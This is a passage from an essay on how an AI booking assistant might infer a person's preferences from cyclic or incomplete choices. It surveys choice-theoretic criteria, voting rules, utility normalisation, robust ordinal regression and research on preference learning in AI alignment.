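Dubra and colleagues assume that preferences are transitive, so their theorem does not apply directly to a person who chooses in circles. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel instead propose counting x as better than y if she never chooses y when x is available.

In the earlier case, the person with the cycle also chooses A when offered all three. She never takes B when A is available, and never takes C when B is available, so the criterion ranks A above B and B above C. But she has taken each of A and C when the other was available, so the criterion doesn't rank that pair, whereas the swaps index ranked A above C. If all three are on offer, the assistant can still book A, because the criterion ranks nothing above it.

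The criterion can't produce a cycle if the data include a choice from every menu. If it ranked some options in a cycle, those options would together form a menu, and she would have chosen one of them while an option ranked above it was available, which contradicts the ranking. If the assistant has seen only the three choices from pairs, it has no choice from the menu of all three options, so this argument fails and the criterion reproduces her cycle.

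A single slip is also enough to leave a pair undecided. If someone chooses A over B nine times in ten, the chance that ten observations all favour A is about 35 per cent, and with twenty observations it falls to 12 per cent. The assistant can therefore decide fewer pairs as it observes more choices. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion is "not universally discerning" and allow refinements, such as ignoring choices the person made when she misunderstood the options.

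Other criteria start from her comparisons between pairs. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, shows that only one method of inferring her true preferences from intransitive comparisons has a few sensible properties. The method ranks x at least as high as y exactly when x does at least as well as y against every option. In the bare cycle, A fails this test against B, because B beats C and A does not. The other two preferences fail in the same way, so the method ranks none of the three options above another.

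The transitive core can be more informative when the inconsistency comes from differences too small for a person to notice. Suppose someone can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes to her coffee, but prefers two lumps to none. She is indifferent between none and one, and between one and two. The core ranks two lumps above one because she likes unsweetened coffee as much as coffee with one lump but less than coffee with two. It ranks one lump above none for a similar reason. The result is a complete ranking that she could not have reported herself.

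Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, use two records of a person's preferences. One contains the comparisons she finds obvious, which are transitive but may have gaps. The other contains her choices from pairs, which have no gaps but may form cycles. If A is obviously better than B, and she would choose B over C, she must also choose A over C. Suppose her choices form the cycle A over B, B over C, and C over A. Because she chooses C over A, "A over B" can't be one of her obvious preferences, and the same reasoning rules out "B over C" and "C over A". For lotteries, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, look for the largest part of a person's preferences that is transitive, fits with the rest in the same way, and ranks two lotteries the same after each is mixed with the same third lottery.

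### How much soda is a household willing to give up?

When a shopper has no best-fitting utility function, Chen and colleagues compare baskets using every utility function that fits well enough. One basket is robustly preferred to another if, for some level of fit, every utility function that fits at least that well ranks the first basket at least as high as the second. When best-fitting functions exist, this means that all of them rank the first basket at least as high.

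They tried this on two years of supermarket scanner data from 267 American households that regularly bought soda. Even after excluding a few very erratic households, the researchers found only 16 whose choices some sensible utility function could explain exactly. They asked how much more of other soft drinks a household would need to make up for a 25 per cent cut in soda. For each household, they calculated a lower threshold for this increase, below which the robust preference favours the old basket, and an upper threshold, above which it favours the new one. Between the two, there is no robust preference.

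Under one standard measure of fit, the median lower threshold was 10 per cent and the median upper threshold was 63 per cent. The upper threshold was 144 per cent or more for a quarter of the households. If every household received 40 per cent more of the other drinks, about 40 per cent would robustly prefer the new basket and about 10 per cent the old one, while the method would not determine which basket the remaining half prefer.

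Two other measures of fit gave similar results. The choice of measure still matters in principle, and Chen and colleagues construct an example in which three measures lead to three different sets of robust preferences.

### Treating a cycle as a tie

Another way to reach a partial ranking is to delete the contradictions from the data. Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues (2023) developed such a method for elections in *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm*, but it can also use a person's repeated choices as votes. They argue that if one vote puts A over B, another B over C and another C over A, there is no principled way to rank any of the three options above another, so they treat the three votes as a tie and remove them.

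A circulation is a collection of votes in which every option wins as often as it loses. The method removes the largest circulation, and the remaining votes never form a cycle. If several circulations are equally large, it removes one that leaves preferences between as many pairs of options as possible, and the resulting partial ranking is provably unique. Removing as few votes as possible can produce two rankings that contradict each other, even though it may seem more cautious.

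The method removes every choice in the bare cycle, but it leaves four of the 300 choices from the previous section. The person chose A over B 61 times out of 100, B over C 60 times and C over A 59 times. In total, the person chose A 102 times and B and C 99 times each. The largest circulation contains 296 choices, leaving two choices of A over B and two of A over C. The method therefore ranks A above C, which is surprising because the person chose C over A 59 times out of 100.

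If she had chosen C over A 61 times instead of 59, the method would have left only two of her choices, both of C over B, even though she chose B in 60 of the 100 comparisons between those two. The method is therefore less cautious than it looks, because removing circulations can produce a preference that most of her direct choices contradict. Requiring all her choices to agree would leave every pair open.

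### What to choose when the candidates disagree

An assistant that can't rank the options may still have to book one. Maximality is a permissive rule that allows any option unless another is better under every candidate. In the four-option example, no option is better than another under every candidate, so the assistant may book A, B, C or S.

A stricter rule is E-admissibility, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi. It allows an option only if the option is best under some candidate or some weighted average of the candidates. A is best under u1, B under u2 and C under u3, so all three pass. S is not best under any of these three candidates.

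No weighting makes S the best option either. The utilities of A, B and C add up to 1.7 under u1, 1.5 under u2 and 1.9 under u3, so they add up to at least 1.5 under any weighting. At least one of the three is therefore worth 0.5 or more, while S is always worth 0.4. Rescaling a candidate's utilities doesn't affect this result, because a different weighting can always undo the change, so E-admissibility doesn't require normalisation.

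Someone might still want the assistant to book S, since it is the only option that no candidate rates at 0. Maximality keeps S available, and the assistant could then be cautious by using maximin to choose among the remaining options. E-admissibility rules S out before that step.

If the assistant may choose by lottery, the two rules no longer differ. If no weighting makes an option best, there is a lottery over the other options that every candidate prefers to it. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, and the equal lottery over A, B and C is an example. But after the draw the person gets A, B or C, and one of the candidates rates that option at 0. So it matters whether the assistant should compare whole lotteries or the options the person could end up with.

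### Should you take the sugar?

Hare (2010) raises this problem in *Take the sugar* with a game. You have no preference between two prizes, A and B, and adding a dollar to either one would not change that. A coin toss decides which prize goes into the left box and which into the right. You can't see inside, but you see someone add a dollar to the right box.

| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
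|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A and a dollar | B and a dollar |
| Take the left box | B | A |

You may obviously take the right box. The dispute is about whether you may take the left one.

One argument for allowing it is that if you could look inside the boxes, you would have no preference between them, whichever way the coin had landed. It seems reasonable to adopt the attitude you know you would have if fully informed. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a general principle along these lines: you may choose an option if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative.

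On the other side, Hare points out that the dollar gives you a reason to take the right box, and you have no comparable reason to take the left one. He also compares the game to one with a single box, which contains either A or B and which you may take with or without an extra dollar. There you should clearly take the dollar. The chances are the same in both games, so if only the chances matter, you should take the right box in the first game too.

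Hare develops this into his theory of prospectism, which allows an option only if it has the highest expected utility under some completion of your preferences. This is close to E-admissibility. The right box has higher expected utility under every completion. The difference is half the value of the dollar when it comes with A plus half its value when it comes with B.

Bales and colleagues reply that we should take the dollar in the single-box game because doing so is better whatever the box contains. If a die decides the contents, so that the box contains A only on a six, we should still take the dollar. But if the same die is used in the two-box game, so that A is in the right box only on a six, prospectism allows us to take the left box, since some completions value A far more than B. Bales and colleagues also deny that the dollar is a reason on its own, because we can only get it by giving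 up the prize in the other box.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend taking the dollar. They argue that we can't always adopt the attitudes of our better-informed selves. Suppose you can bet on heads or on tails, and a winning bet adds a dollar to the prize you will get anyway. You will prefer one bet to the other once you know how the coin landed, but you should be indifferent before the toss. So anyone who wants to adopt the informed self's lack of preference in Hare's game needs to explain why that attitude is different from the informed self's preference between the bets.

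They also give an example about jobs. One job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a coin toss between a job at $100,000 with 55 days and one at $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might have no preference between the first job and either of the other two. But the coin toss gives her, on average, $150,000 and 30 days. If each extra dollar matters as much to her as the last, and so does each extra day, she should prefer the first job to the toss, however she weighs money against holidays.

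This seems to me the better model for an assistant that has to choose before the coin lands. Every candidate ranks the right box higher, and an assistant that ignored this would discard one of the few things they agree on. If it played a hundred rounds for someone and always took the left box, she would probably end up with a similar mix of prizes but a hundred dollars less.

However, Doody proves in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that no decision theory for such preferences can meet all of a small set of plausible requirements, so each side has to give up at least one.

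### Is it a problem if the candidates rarely agree?

The main objection to requiring agreement is that it often decides nothing. It settles none of the six pairs in the four-option example, and it left the question undecided for half the households at a plausible level of compensation. Adding another candidate ranking can't help, because it can remove an agreement but never create one.

Defenders reply that the rule picks no winner because the evidence doesn't support one. In the bare cycle, the person's choice of A over B suggests that A is better. But her choices of B over C and C over A together suggest that B is better than A. Without other evidence, an assistant that announced a winner would be making up a preference for her.

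This reply is convincing if there is no fact about which candidate is right. It is weaker if one of them is her true ranking and the evidence favours some candidates over others. In the previous section's near-tie, ABC had a probability of about 61 per cent. An assistant that required ABC, CAB and BCA to agree would ignore this, and would do so even if the probability were 95 per cent. The reply also doesn't help the assistant decide what to book.

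Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) argues that an AI system making important decisions about people's lives should not have a single complete ranking as its objective. The paper starts from results in population ethics, where plausible principles about which populations are better lead to contradictions. Eckersley calls such rankings a "type error" in ethics, borrowing the programming term for using the wrong kind of data. He suggests using either a partial ranking, which leaves some comparisons open, or a probability distribution over complete rankings.

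He shows that if principles lead to a cycle, a partial ranking has to leave at least two of the cycle's comparisons uncertain. If the system drops only "C over A" and keeps "A over B" and "B over C", transitivity forces it to put A over C, which reverses the dropped preference instead of leaving it open.

A probability distribution over rankings also needs a minimum amount of uncertainty. Each ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the probabilities of the three preferences add up to at most 2, and at least one preference has a probability of two thirds or less. Giving u1, u2 and u3 equal probability gives each preference a probability of exactly two thirds.

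Eckersley is mainly concerned with conflicts between ethical principles, where a wrong decision could be disastrous. Much less is at stake when someone's hotel bookings form a cycle, so an arbitrary choice may do little harm. But his point about cycles applies in both cases, because it depends only on transitivity.

The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a different reason to leave some comparisons open. Goodman (2021) sets out her argument in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. It has the same form as the earlier argument about two careers and a small pay rise. Suppose you have tasted apple pie and lemon sorbet, and neither seems tastier. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but you still might not prefer the improved pie to the sorbet. Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.

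On her view, when the reasons don't settle a choice in this way, you can create a new reason by committing to one of the options. Goodman infers that AI systems can't resolve such choices and shouldn't try. He argues that they need an objective that reduces everything to a single number, which can't represent parity. He adds that a system can't learn someone's values in advance if that person partly decides them by choosing.

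The first part of this argument rules out a single utility function, but an assistant could use several candidates. One could rank the sorbet above both versions of the pie and another could rank it below both, as long as each ranked the pie with cream above the plain one. An assistant that required the candidates to agree would add the cream if it had already settled on pie, but would draw no conclusion about whether pie or sorbet is better. That matches Chang's description of the case.

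Goodman's second point is harder to answer, because no set of candidates can substitute for a person's own commitment. Even so, it is a better argument for letting her choose her career than for letting her choose her dessert. Goodman notes that hard choices can be small and that there is no obvious way to predict them. An assistant that handed every one of them back to her might not save her much time.

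## Voting and averaging over the candidates

An assistant that has to book something can treat each candidate ranking as a ballot and use a voting rule to choose an option. If the candidates come with utilities, it can average each option's utilities instead. Both methods give every candidate some influence on the result.

The economists Green and Hojman, in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, explain inconsistent choices as a compromise, a little like a vote, among conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time. They infer the preferences from the choices. More than one set of preferences can usually explain the same choices, so they calculate only bounds on how much a change would benefit the person. An assistant can hold a vote without accepting this theory, because the candidates may just be rival guesses about one true ranking.

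### Majority voting brings the cycle back

The simplest voting method compares the options two at a time and, in each pair, prefers the option that a majority of the candidate rankings place higher. In the four-option example, this gives the following results.

| Pair | u1 | u2 | u3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| C or A | A | C | C | C |
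| A or S | A | S | A | A |
| B or S | B | B | S | B |
| C or S | S | C | C | C |

S loses to the other three options, which form the person's original cycle. The cycle remains because each candidate reverses a different one of her three preferences, and the other two candidates outvote it on that preference.

Weighting the candidates unequally may not help either. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, allow a person's conflicting preferences to differ in strength. But as long as each of the three candidates has less than half the total weight, a weighted majority vote still produces the same cycle, so we can't infer the right weights from her choices.

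More elaborate majority rules also end in a tie. The Copeland rule counts how many other options each option beats, and A, B and C each beat two. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs in total. For the bare cycle, ABC, BCA and CAB each have four disagreements and the other rankings have five, so the three candidates tie. Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, measure how often two rankings would disagree about the best option on a randomly chosen menu, and propose voting rules that maximise expected agreement. If menus of the same size are equally likely, these rules also leave the three candidates tied.

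The reason is the symmetry of the cycle. The renaming described earlier (A as B, B as C and C as A) turns the three candidates into one another, so the set of candidates stays the same. A rule that treats all candidates alike must then give the same result as before, and if it also treats all options alike, it must rename the winner. So if A wins, B and C must win too. This applies to every such rule that uses only the rankings, including the Borda rule. In the four-option example, such a rule could pick out S, but it couldn't separate A, B and C.

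### Does Arrow's theorem apply to one person?

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can meet four conditions at once:

- It turns every possible set of individual rankings into one complete, transitive ranking.
- If every voter ranks x above y, so does the result.
- The result for x and y depends only on how the voters rank those two options.
- No single voter dictates the result.

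The first condition is the doubtful one here. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* explains that this framework looks for a rule that covers the possible combinations of individual rankings. Candidate rankings can't differ in every way that people's rankings can, because they all have to fit the same person's choices.

Suppose there are three options and the assistant has seen one choice from each pair. Eight records are possible. Six are consistent and leave one candidate each, and the other two are cycles and leave three. For these eight records, a simple rule meets the remaining conditions: follow the candidates where they agree, and declare a tie where they don't. (A lone candidate does decide the result, but it has no rivals to overrule.)

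The problem returns once the records can also contain gaps. If the person prefers A to B and has never compared C with either, the candidate rankings are ABC, ACB and CAB. Two of the three rank A above C, and two rank C above B. In the bare cycle, every pair also splits two to one. A rule that decides each pair separately and treats all options alike and all candidates alike must count those splits as ties, because otherwise it would produce a cycle. It must therefore also tie A with C and C with B here. Transitivity then ties A with B, even though every candidate ranks A above B.

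One of the conditions must therefore be given up, for one person as for many. The ban on dictators is easier to give up here than in politics because a ranking, unlike a citizen whose vote never counts, has no interests of its own. Choosing the single closest ranking amounts to appointing a dictator, which is reasonable if there is evidence for that ranking. Averaging and the Borda rule instead give up the condition that other options can't affect how two options are ranked against each other.

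### Leaving the choice to chance

The assistant could also draw one candidate at random and book that candidate's top-ranked option. In the four-option example, A, B and C would each have a one in three chance. This method treats the candidates alike and needs no utilities, but it never selects a compromise that no candidate ranks first. If S were worth 0.95 under all three candidates instead of 0.4, it would come second in each. The assistant would still never book it, although A, B and C are each worth 0 under one of the candidates.

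A maximal lottery would book S in that case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule to the mathematicians Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn. The margin of x over y is the share of voters who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero. An option that beats every other by majority, as S does at 0.95, gets all the probability. With S back at 0.4, the maximal lottery gives A, B and C equal chances, just as the random draw does.

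Small changes in the data also change the rule's probabilities only a little. If we count each of the person's choices in the earlier near-tie as a vote, the margins are 0.22 for A over B, 0.20 for B over C and 0.18 for C over A. The maximal lottery makes each option's probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so the system books A with a probability of 33 per cent, B with 30 per cent and C with 37 per cent. If she had chosen C over A 61 times instead of 59, the probabilities would have been about 31, 34 and 34 per cent. The same change switched the booking from A to C when the system used the single closest ranking.

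### Averaging the utilities

Unlike these rules, averaging uses the sizes of the utilities, and it breaks the tie in the four-option example. A has an average of (1 + 0 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63. B has 0.57, C has 0.50 and S has 0.40, so the assistant books A. A wins because its 0.9 under u3 is the highest of the three middle values.

The best argument for averaging is that if one of the candidates is the person's true utility function and all three are equally probable, an option's average utility across the candidates is its expected utility. If there is no fact about which candidate is right, this argument no longer applies, and averaging is just one way of giving the candidates equal weight.

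Averaging is safer for filling gaps than for repairing cycles. Every completion keeps all the preferences the person has expressed, so an average of completions keeps them too. But an average of repairs can fit her choices worse than any of the repairs does. For example, the average of u1 and u3 gives A 0.95, C 0.50 and B 0.35. The order ACB reverses two of her preferences, while u1 and u3 each reverse only one. (The average of all three candidates gives ABC, which reverses one.)

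A more basic problem is that choices reveal little about the sizes of utilities. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under the usual models of noisy choice, we can't always tell which of two options has the higher average utility in a group, even if we know exactly how often people choose each. The same is true of one person whose preferences vary. Suppose that on two mornings out of three she prefers the train to the plane by 0.98 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and on the third she prefers the plane by 3. She chooses each about half the time, as someone who is always indifferent would, but her average utility for the plane is about 0.35 higher.

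This ignorance can lead to poor choices. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and others about groups of people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. The result compares the average utility of the best option with the average utility a rule achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. When people choose the better option very reliably, the best option can be about η/2 times as good as the outcome of a maximal lottery, where η measures that reliability. No rule has a better worst case if each person makes only one comparison. Standard reward training without a penalty for moving away from the original model can lose at least twice as much. The loss grows with reliability because someone who always picks the better option reveals nothing about how much better it is.

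If the assistant has only comparisons and no utilities it can trust, there is a case for using a lottery instead of an average. Better evidence may make the lottery unnecessary. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that a second comparison from each person, or the time people take to answer, can provide some of the information missing from single choices.

### Choosing a common scale

Utilities from different candidates also need a common scale. If we double every number in u2, it still describes the same preferences, because utilities have no natural unit. But B's average rises from 0.57 to 0.90, so the assistant books B instead of A. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's problem remains when voters have utilities that can't be compared between voters. Averaging avoids the problem only by assuming a common scale.

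There are several ways to construct one. Range normalisation sets each candidate's worst option to 0 and its best to 1, as in the example. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* also describes max-mean normalisation, which sets the difference between a candidate's best option and its average option to 1. Variance normalisation gives all candidates' utilities the same variance. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends variance normalisation as the most plausible way to give each person or moral theory an equal say.

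| Option | Average with range normalisation | With variance normalisation | With max-mean normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| S | 0.40 | −0.33 | −0.27 |

The last two columns set each candidate's average option to 0. All three methods give the same order here, but they can disagree. Suppose two candidates rate ten trips. The first rates trip X at 1, trip Y at 0 and the other eight at 0.5. The second rates Y and four of those eight at 1, and X and the remaining four at 0. Range normalisation puts the four trips other than Y that the second candidate rates at 1 first, with an average of 0.75 compared with 0.5 for X, but variance normalisation puts X first.

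Variance normalisation favours X because the first candidate distinguishes between so few trips that its utilities have a small variance. Stretching them to the standard variance gives its preference for X more weight. This gives the candidates equal weight in one sense, but the assistant would book a trip whose utility is as low as any under one candidate, when four other trips have high utility under one candidate and acceptable utility under the other. One of those four looks like the better booking.

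Range normalisation has a weakness too, because a single terrible option can change the result. Suppose we add a fifth option, D, to the four-option example, worth 0 under u2 and u3 but −9 under u1. Range normalisation then squeezes u1's values for A, B, S and C into the range from 0.9 to 1. The averages become C 0.80, B 0.66, A 0.63 and S 0.58, so adding D makes the assistant book C instead of A, even though it would never book D. Variance normalisation also puts C first in this case. The assistant could avoid such switches by fixing the scale once, using every hotel in the city instead of tonight's shortlist, but someone would have to decide which hotels count.

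### Should equally close candidates count equally?

All these calculations give the candidates equal weight. If each of the person's choices has the same independent chance of being an error, two rankings that contradict the same number of choices explain the data equally well. But their probabilities also depend on how likely each ranking was before the assistant saw her choices. If most guests with similar tastes rank the hotels ABC, the assistant has a reason to give ABC more weight.

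Equal weight also depends on what we count. Suppose a hotel's utility is w × quietness + (1 − w) × cheapness, and the person's past choices fit every w from 0 to 1 equally well. Hotel X scores 1 for quietness and 0 for cheapness, Y scores 0 and 1, and Z scores 0.6 for both.

| Value of w | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | Y, Z, X |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Z, Y, X |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Z, X, Y |
| 0.6 to 1 | X, Z, Y |

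Z comes first in two of the four rankings, but for only a fifth of the values of w. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, a method from decision analysis, uses the share of values rather than the share of rankings. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) describes its two main indices. The rank acceptability index is the probability that an option takes a given place in the ranking, and the pairwise winning index is the probability that one option beats another. With many criteria, analysts estimate these probabilities from a large random sample of the functions that fit. *Scoring from Pairwise Winning Indices* (2021) uses the pairwise indices to give each option a single score.

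The indices can support different bookings. X and Y each come first for 40 per cent of the values of w, so booking either gives the assistant the best chance of picking the person's favourite. But Z beats each of them for 60 per cent of the values, and its average utility is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for each of the others. If it matters how disappointing a mistake would be, the assistant should book Z.

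Measuring volume prevents a small range of w from counting twice just because it contains two rankings. But the volume depends on how we describe the candidates. We assumed that the weights on quietness and cheapness add up to 1 and that all values of w are equally likely. If we instead make the squares of the weights add up to 1 and treat all directions as equally likely, Z's share of first places rises from 20 to 25 per cent with the same data. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* proposes inferring the distribution from what the person says, including statements she is unsure about, instead of assuming a uniform one. That is a better basis for the weights if she has said enough.

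### Choosing one function to represent many

Decision analysts have dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s, although mostly with gaps in preferences rather than cycles. In a family of methods called UTA, a person ranks or compares a few familiar options. Software then looks for utility functions that add up a separate score for each criterion, such as price or quality, and reproduce her answers. Infinitely many functions usually fit. *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation* (2026) notes that analysts can estimate one of them or keep the whole set.

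Robust ordinal regression keeps every value function compatible with the person's preferences. One option is necessarily at least as good as another if every compatible function gives it at least as high a value, and possibly at least as good if at least one does. Acting only on necessary preferences therefore means acting only where all candidates agree, which leaves many pairs undecided.

In *Selection of a representative value function in robust multiple criteria ranking* (2012), Miłosz Kadziński, Salvatore Greco and Roman Słowiński propose choosing one compatible function to represent the rest. Their method makes the difference between two options as large as possible when all functions agree on which is better, and can make it small when they disagree. The person decides which aim has priority. *Selection of a Representative Value Function for Robust Ordinal Regression* (2011), also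 by Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński, extends this approach from one person to groups and accounts for how many members support each preference.

A single function is easier for people to understand and correct than an infinite set. But the method can do little in the four-option example, because no pair is ranked the same way by all three candidates. Arcidiacono (2021), in *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding*, proposes a small family of functions instead. If some compatible functions rank x above y and others rank y above x, the family must contain at least one of each. In the four-option example, this requires all three candidates, because any two of them rank some pair the same way while the third ranks it the opposite way.

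### Testing the methods on simulated people

Kadziński, Michał Wójcik and Krzysztof Ciomek compared 35 such methods in *Review and experimental comparison of ranking and choice procedures* (2022). The methods either select a representative function, apply a decision rule, score the options, or construct a ranking directly. The study used seven measures to assess how well each method recovered a person's true preferences and how much support its recommendations had among the compatible functions. Considering how often each option took the top places helped when choosing a single option. The best methods for ranking emphasised the most frequent positions or the most frequent results of comparing pairs.

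In *Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting* (2022), Wójcik, Kadziński and Ciomek also tested 16 methods for sorting options into classes, such as good, average and poor. They gave each simulated person a random utility function and used it to sort options. They then gave each method three to ten sorted examples per class and had it sort ten new options per class. They varied the numbers of classes, criteria and examples, and how flexible the functions were, which gave 19,200 test cases.

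| How the method selects a function | New options sorted correctly | Average support among compatible functions |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic centre of the compatible set | 83.1% | 84.5% |
| Average of a large sample | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Reproduces the most frequent classes | 81.2% | 89.8% |
| Keeps examples as far as possible from class boundaries | 79.0% | 80.3% |
| Emphasises necessary relations first | 72.9% | 74.0% |
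| Maximises the total value of the examples | 67.8% | 67.7% |

The analytic centre is a point in the set of compatible functions that is well away from all the set's boundaries. Its lead over the sample average was largest with only three examples per class, when it scored 77.1 per cent against 74.6. With ten examples per class, the scores were 87.9 and 86.7 per cent. Methods based on necessary and possible relations did much worse. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that these relations often contain too little information, because they show only whether every function agrees or at least one does, not how many agree.

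These results support averaging when a person has a true utility function and the assistant hasn't seen enough of it. They are weaker evidence about cycles, because the simulated people never contradicted themselves. Wójcik's doctoral thesis includes both studies, and Kamiński (2025) objects in a review of it, *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej Michała Wójcika*, that the conclusions are too strong because they depend on assumptions such as how the experimenters generated the test cases. The second column of results also favours some methods almost by design, because a method that looks for the most frequent classes will choose classes with a lot of support.

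Nearly all the candidates can support an answer that doesn't match the person's preferences. Wójcik and colleagues sorted thirty European cities into classes by environmental performance, using nine of them as examples. About 94 per cent of the sampled functions put Paris in the top class, but the simulated person's own function put it in the middle one.

### Adding up separate preferences

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a method that combines a person's separate preferences directly into one utility function, without using candidate rankings. In his first version, each preference raises the utility of the preferred option and lowers the utility of the other by the same amount, in proportion to the preference's strength.

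He then found a counterexample. Suppose a person has five equally strong preferences: A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D and B over E. If each adds a half to the preferred option and subtracts a half from the other, A and B both end up with 1, although she prefers A to B. B ties with A only because she has compared it with more options that are worse. If she also preferred B to a sixth option, B would score higher than A. Including the preference for A over C also doubles the difference between A and C from 1 to 2, even though that preference already follows from A over B and B over C.

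Armstrong's revised method treats the strength of each preference as a target for the difference between the two options' utilities. It chooses the utilities that miss these targets by the least, squaring each miss and giving stronger preferences more weight. In the counterexample, if we set B's utility to 0, A gets 2/3, C gets −2/3, and D and E each get −1. So A ranks above B, and the difference between A and C is 4/3.

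For the bare cycle with equal strengths, the method gives A, B and C the same utility, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Unequal strengths can break the tie. If the preference for A over B has a strength of 3, B over C has 2 and C over A has 1, then A's utility is 2.27 above C's and B's is 0.36 above C's. The method overrides the weakest preference, C over A, which is a sensible way to repair a cycle if the assistant can measure strength. Armstrong also allows for preferences about preferences. Someone who thinks she pays too much attention to price could reduce the strength of her preferences for cheap hotels.

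The method has more trouble with gaps in the person's preferences. If no chain of preferences connects two groups of options, the method gives both groups the same average utility. An option S that the person has never compared with anything therefore gets the average utility of A, B and C, if they form the only other group. This can give odd results, as in Armstrong's example of a sorting robot. Common sense suggests that an object's utility should fall from 0 to −4 as it moves along a conveyor belt and out of the room. But the method sets the average to 0, so an object gets a positive utility simply for being at the start of the belt.

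### When training reverses a unanimous preference

If every candidate rates x above y, then so does their average. AI training methods can fail to preserve such unanimous preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry training preserves them if the model can give each option any score, in which case it ranks the options as the Borda rule would. But real models calculate scores from the options' features, and Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that training under this restriction can rank y above x even when every voter prefers x.

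In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study the problem when the voters are principles, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Like the candidates here, these voters are not people, so the results also apply to candidates that score options in the same simple way.

Their simplest example, retold here with hotels, needs only one voter. She cares twice as much about quietness as about a central location. Hotel P is much more central than Q and equally quiet. Hotel R is very slightly quieter than Q and less central by the same small amount. She therefore likes P best, then R, then Q. Suppose we train a model on her preferences that scores hotels by a weighted sum of the two features, with a limit on the size of the weights. Separating P from the other two improves the fit most, so training puts nearly all the weight on location. The model then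 ranks Q above R, even though she prefers R and her preferences are consistent.

Even without an explicit limit on the weights, training can go wrong when several voters disagree, because their disagreements penalise large weights much as a limit would. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible models can still reverse unanimous preferences. The result covers polynomial scores of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters have suitable limits. The proofs use specially constructed data, so we can't infer from them how often the problem occurs in practice.

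Better training data can help. For models that use a weighted sum, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all combinations of feature differences evenly, each difference has the same overall size, and at least two voters differ. Covering all combinations is not enough if the sizes vary. The problem in the hotel example came from comparing a very large difference with a very small one. A designer can rescale the differences before training, but an assistant that learns from ordinary bookings has little control over which hotels a person compares.

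Even with such ideal data, training can contradict a ranking that the majority supports on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If 51 per cent of the votes favour one option and 49 per cent favour another, a majority rule follows only the larger group, and its choice flips when the percentages are reversed. A compromise that shifts gradually may be better. This is also a reason for an assistant whose candidates are nearly tied to prefer averaging to majority voting, if the utilities and their common scale are reliable.

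## The Borda rule from work on moral uncertainty

Averaging requires utilities on a common scale, and a person's choices may not provide one. Moral philosophers have the same difficulty when they ask what someone should do if she is unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend the Borda rule for theories that only rank her options. Under this rule, an option earns one point in each ranking for every option below it, and the option with the most points in total wins.

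### Moral theories without a common unit

Kant's ethics is their example of a theory that only ranks options. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which of these two differences is bigger. Without an answer, we can't average Kant's theory with others.

Other theories do have units, but they differ. Utilitarians give every extra year of good life the same value, while prioritarians value it more for people who have had less. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of the years lived, and a drug would give someone nine more years. For a sixteen-year-old, the benefit is 25 − 16 = 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so we might set one prioritarian unit equal to nine utilitarian ones. But for a 64-year-old, the benefits are 9 and about 0.54, so the rate would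 be more than sixteen to one. Neither theory gives a reason to pick one rate over the other.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating the theories as voters and weighting each theory's vote by the person's credence in it (how probable she thinks it is). She then needs a voting rule.

### Why not follow the most probable theory?

The simplest approach is to follow the theory with the highest credence, which critics call My Favourite Theory. A close relative, My Favourite Option, chooses the option that is most likely to be the best one. (Gustafsson, who helped to develop versions of the first approach, has since argued that it and the Borda rule both go wrong over some series of choices.)

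MacAskill and colleagues use the case of a judge, Julia, to reject both. Julia is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot if he goes free. She can convict him (A), order a retrial (B) or acquit him (C). She has 35 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks the options ABC from best to worst, 34 per cent in a common-sense theory that ranks them BCA, and 31 per cent in a theory of strict duties that ranks them CBA.

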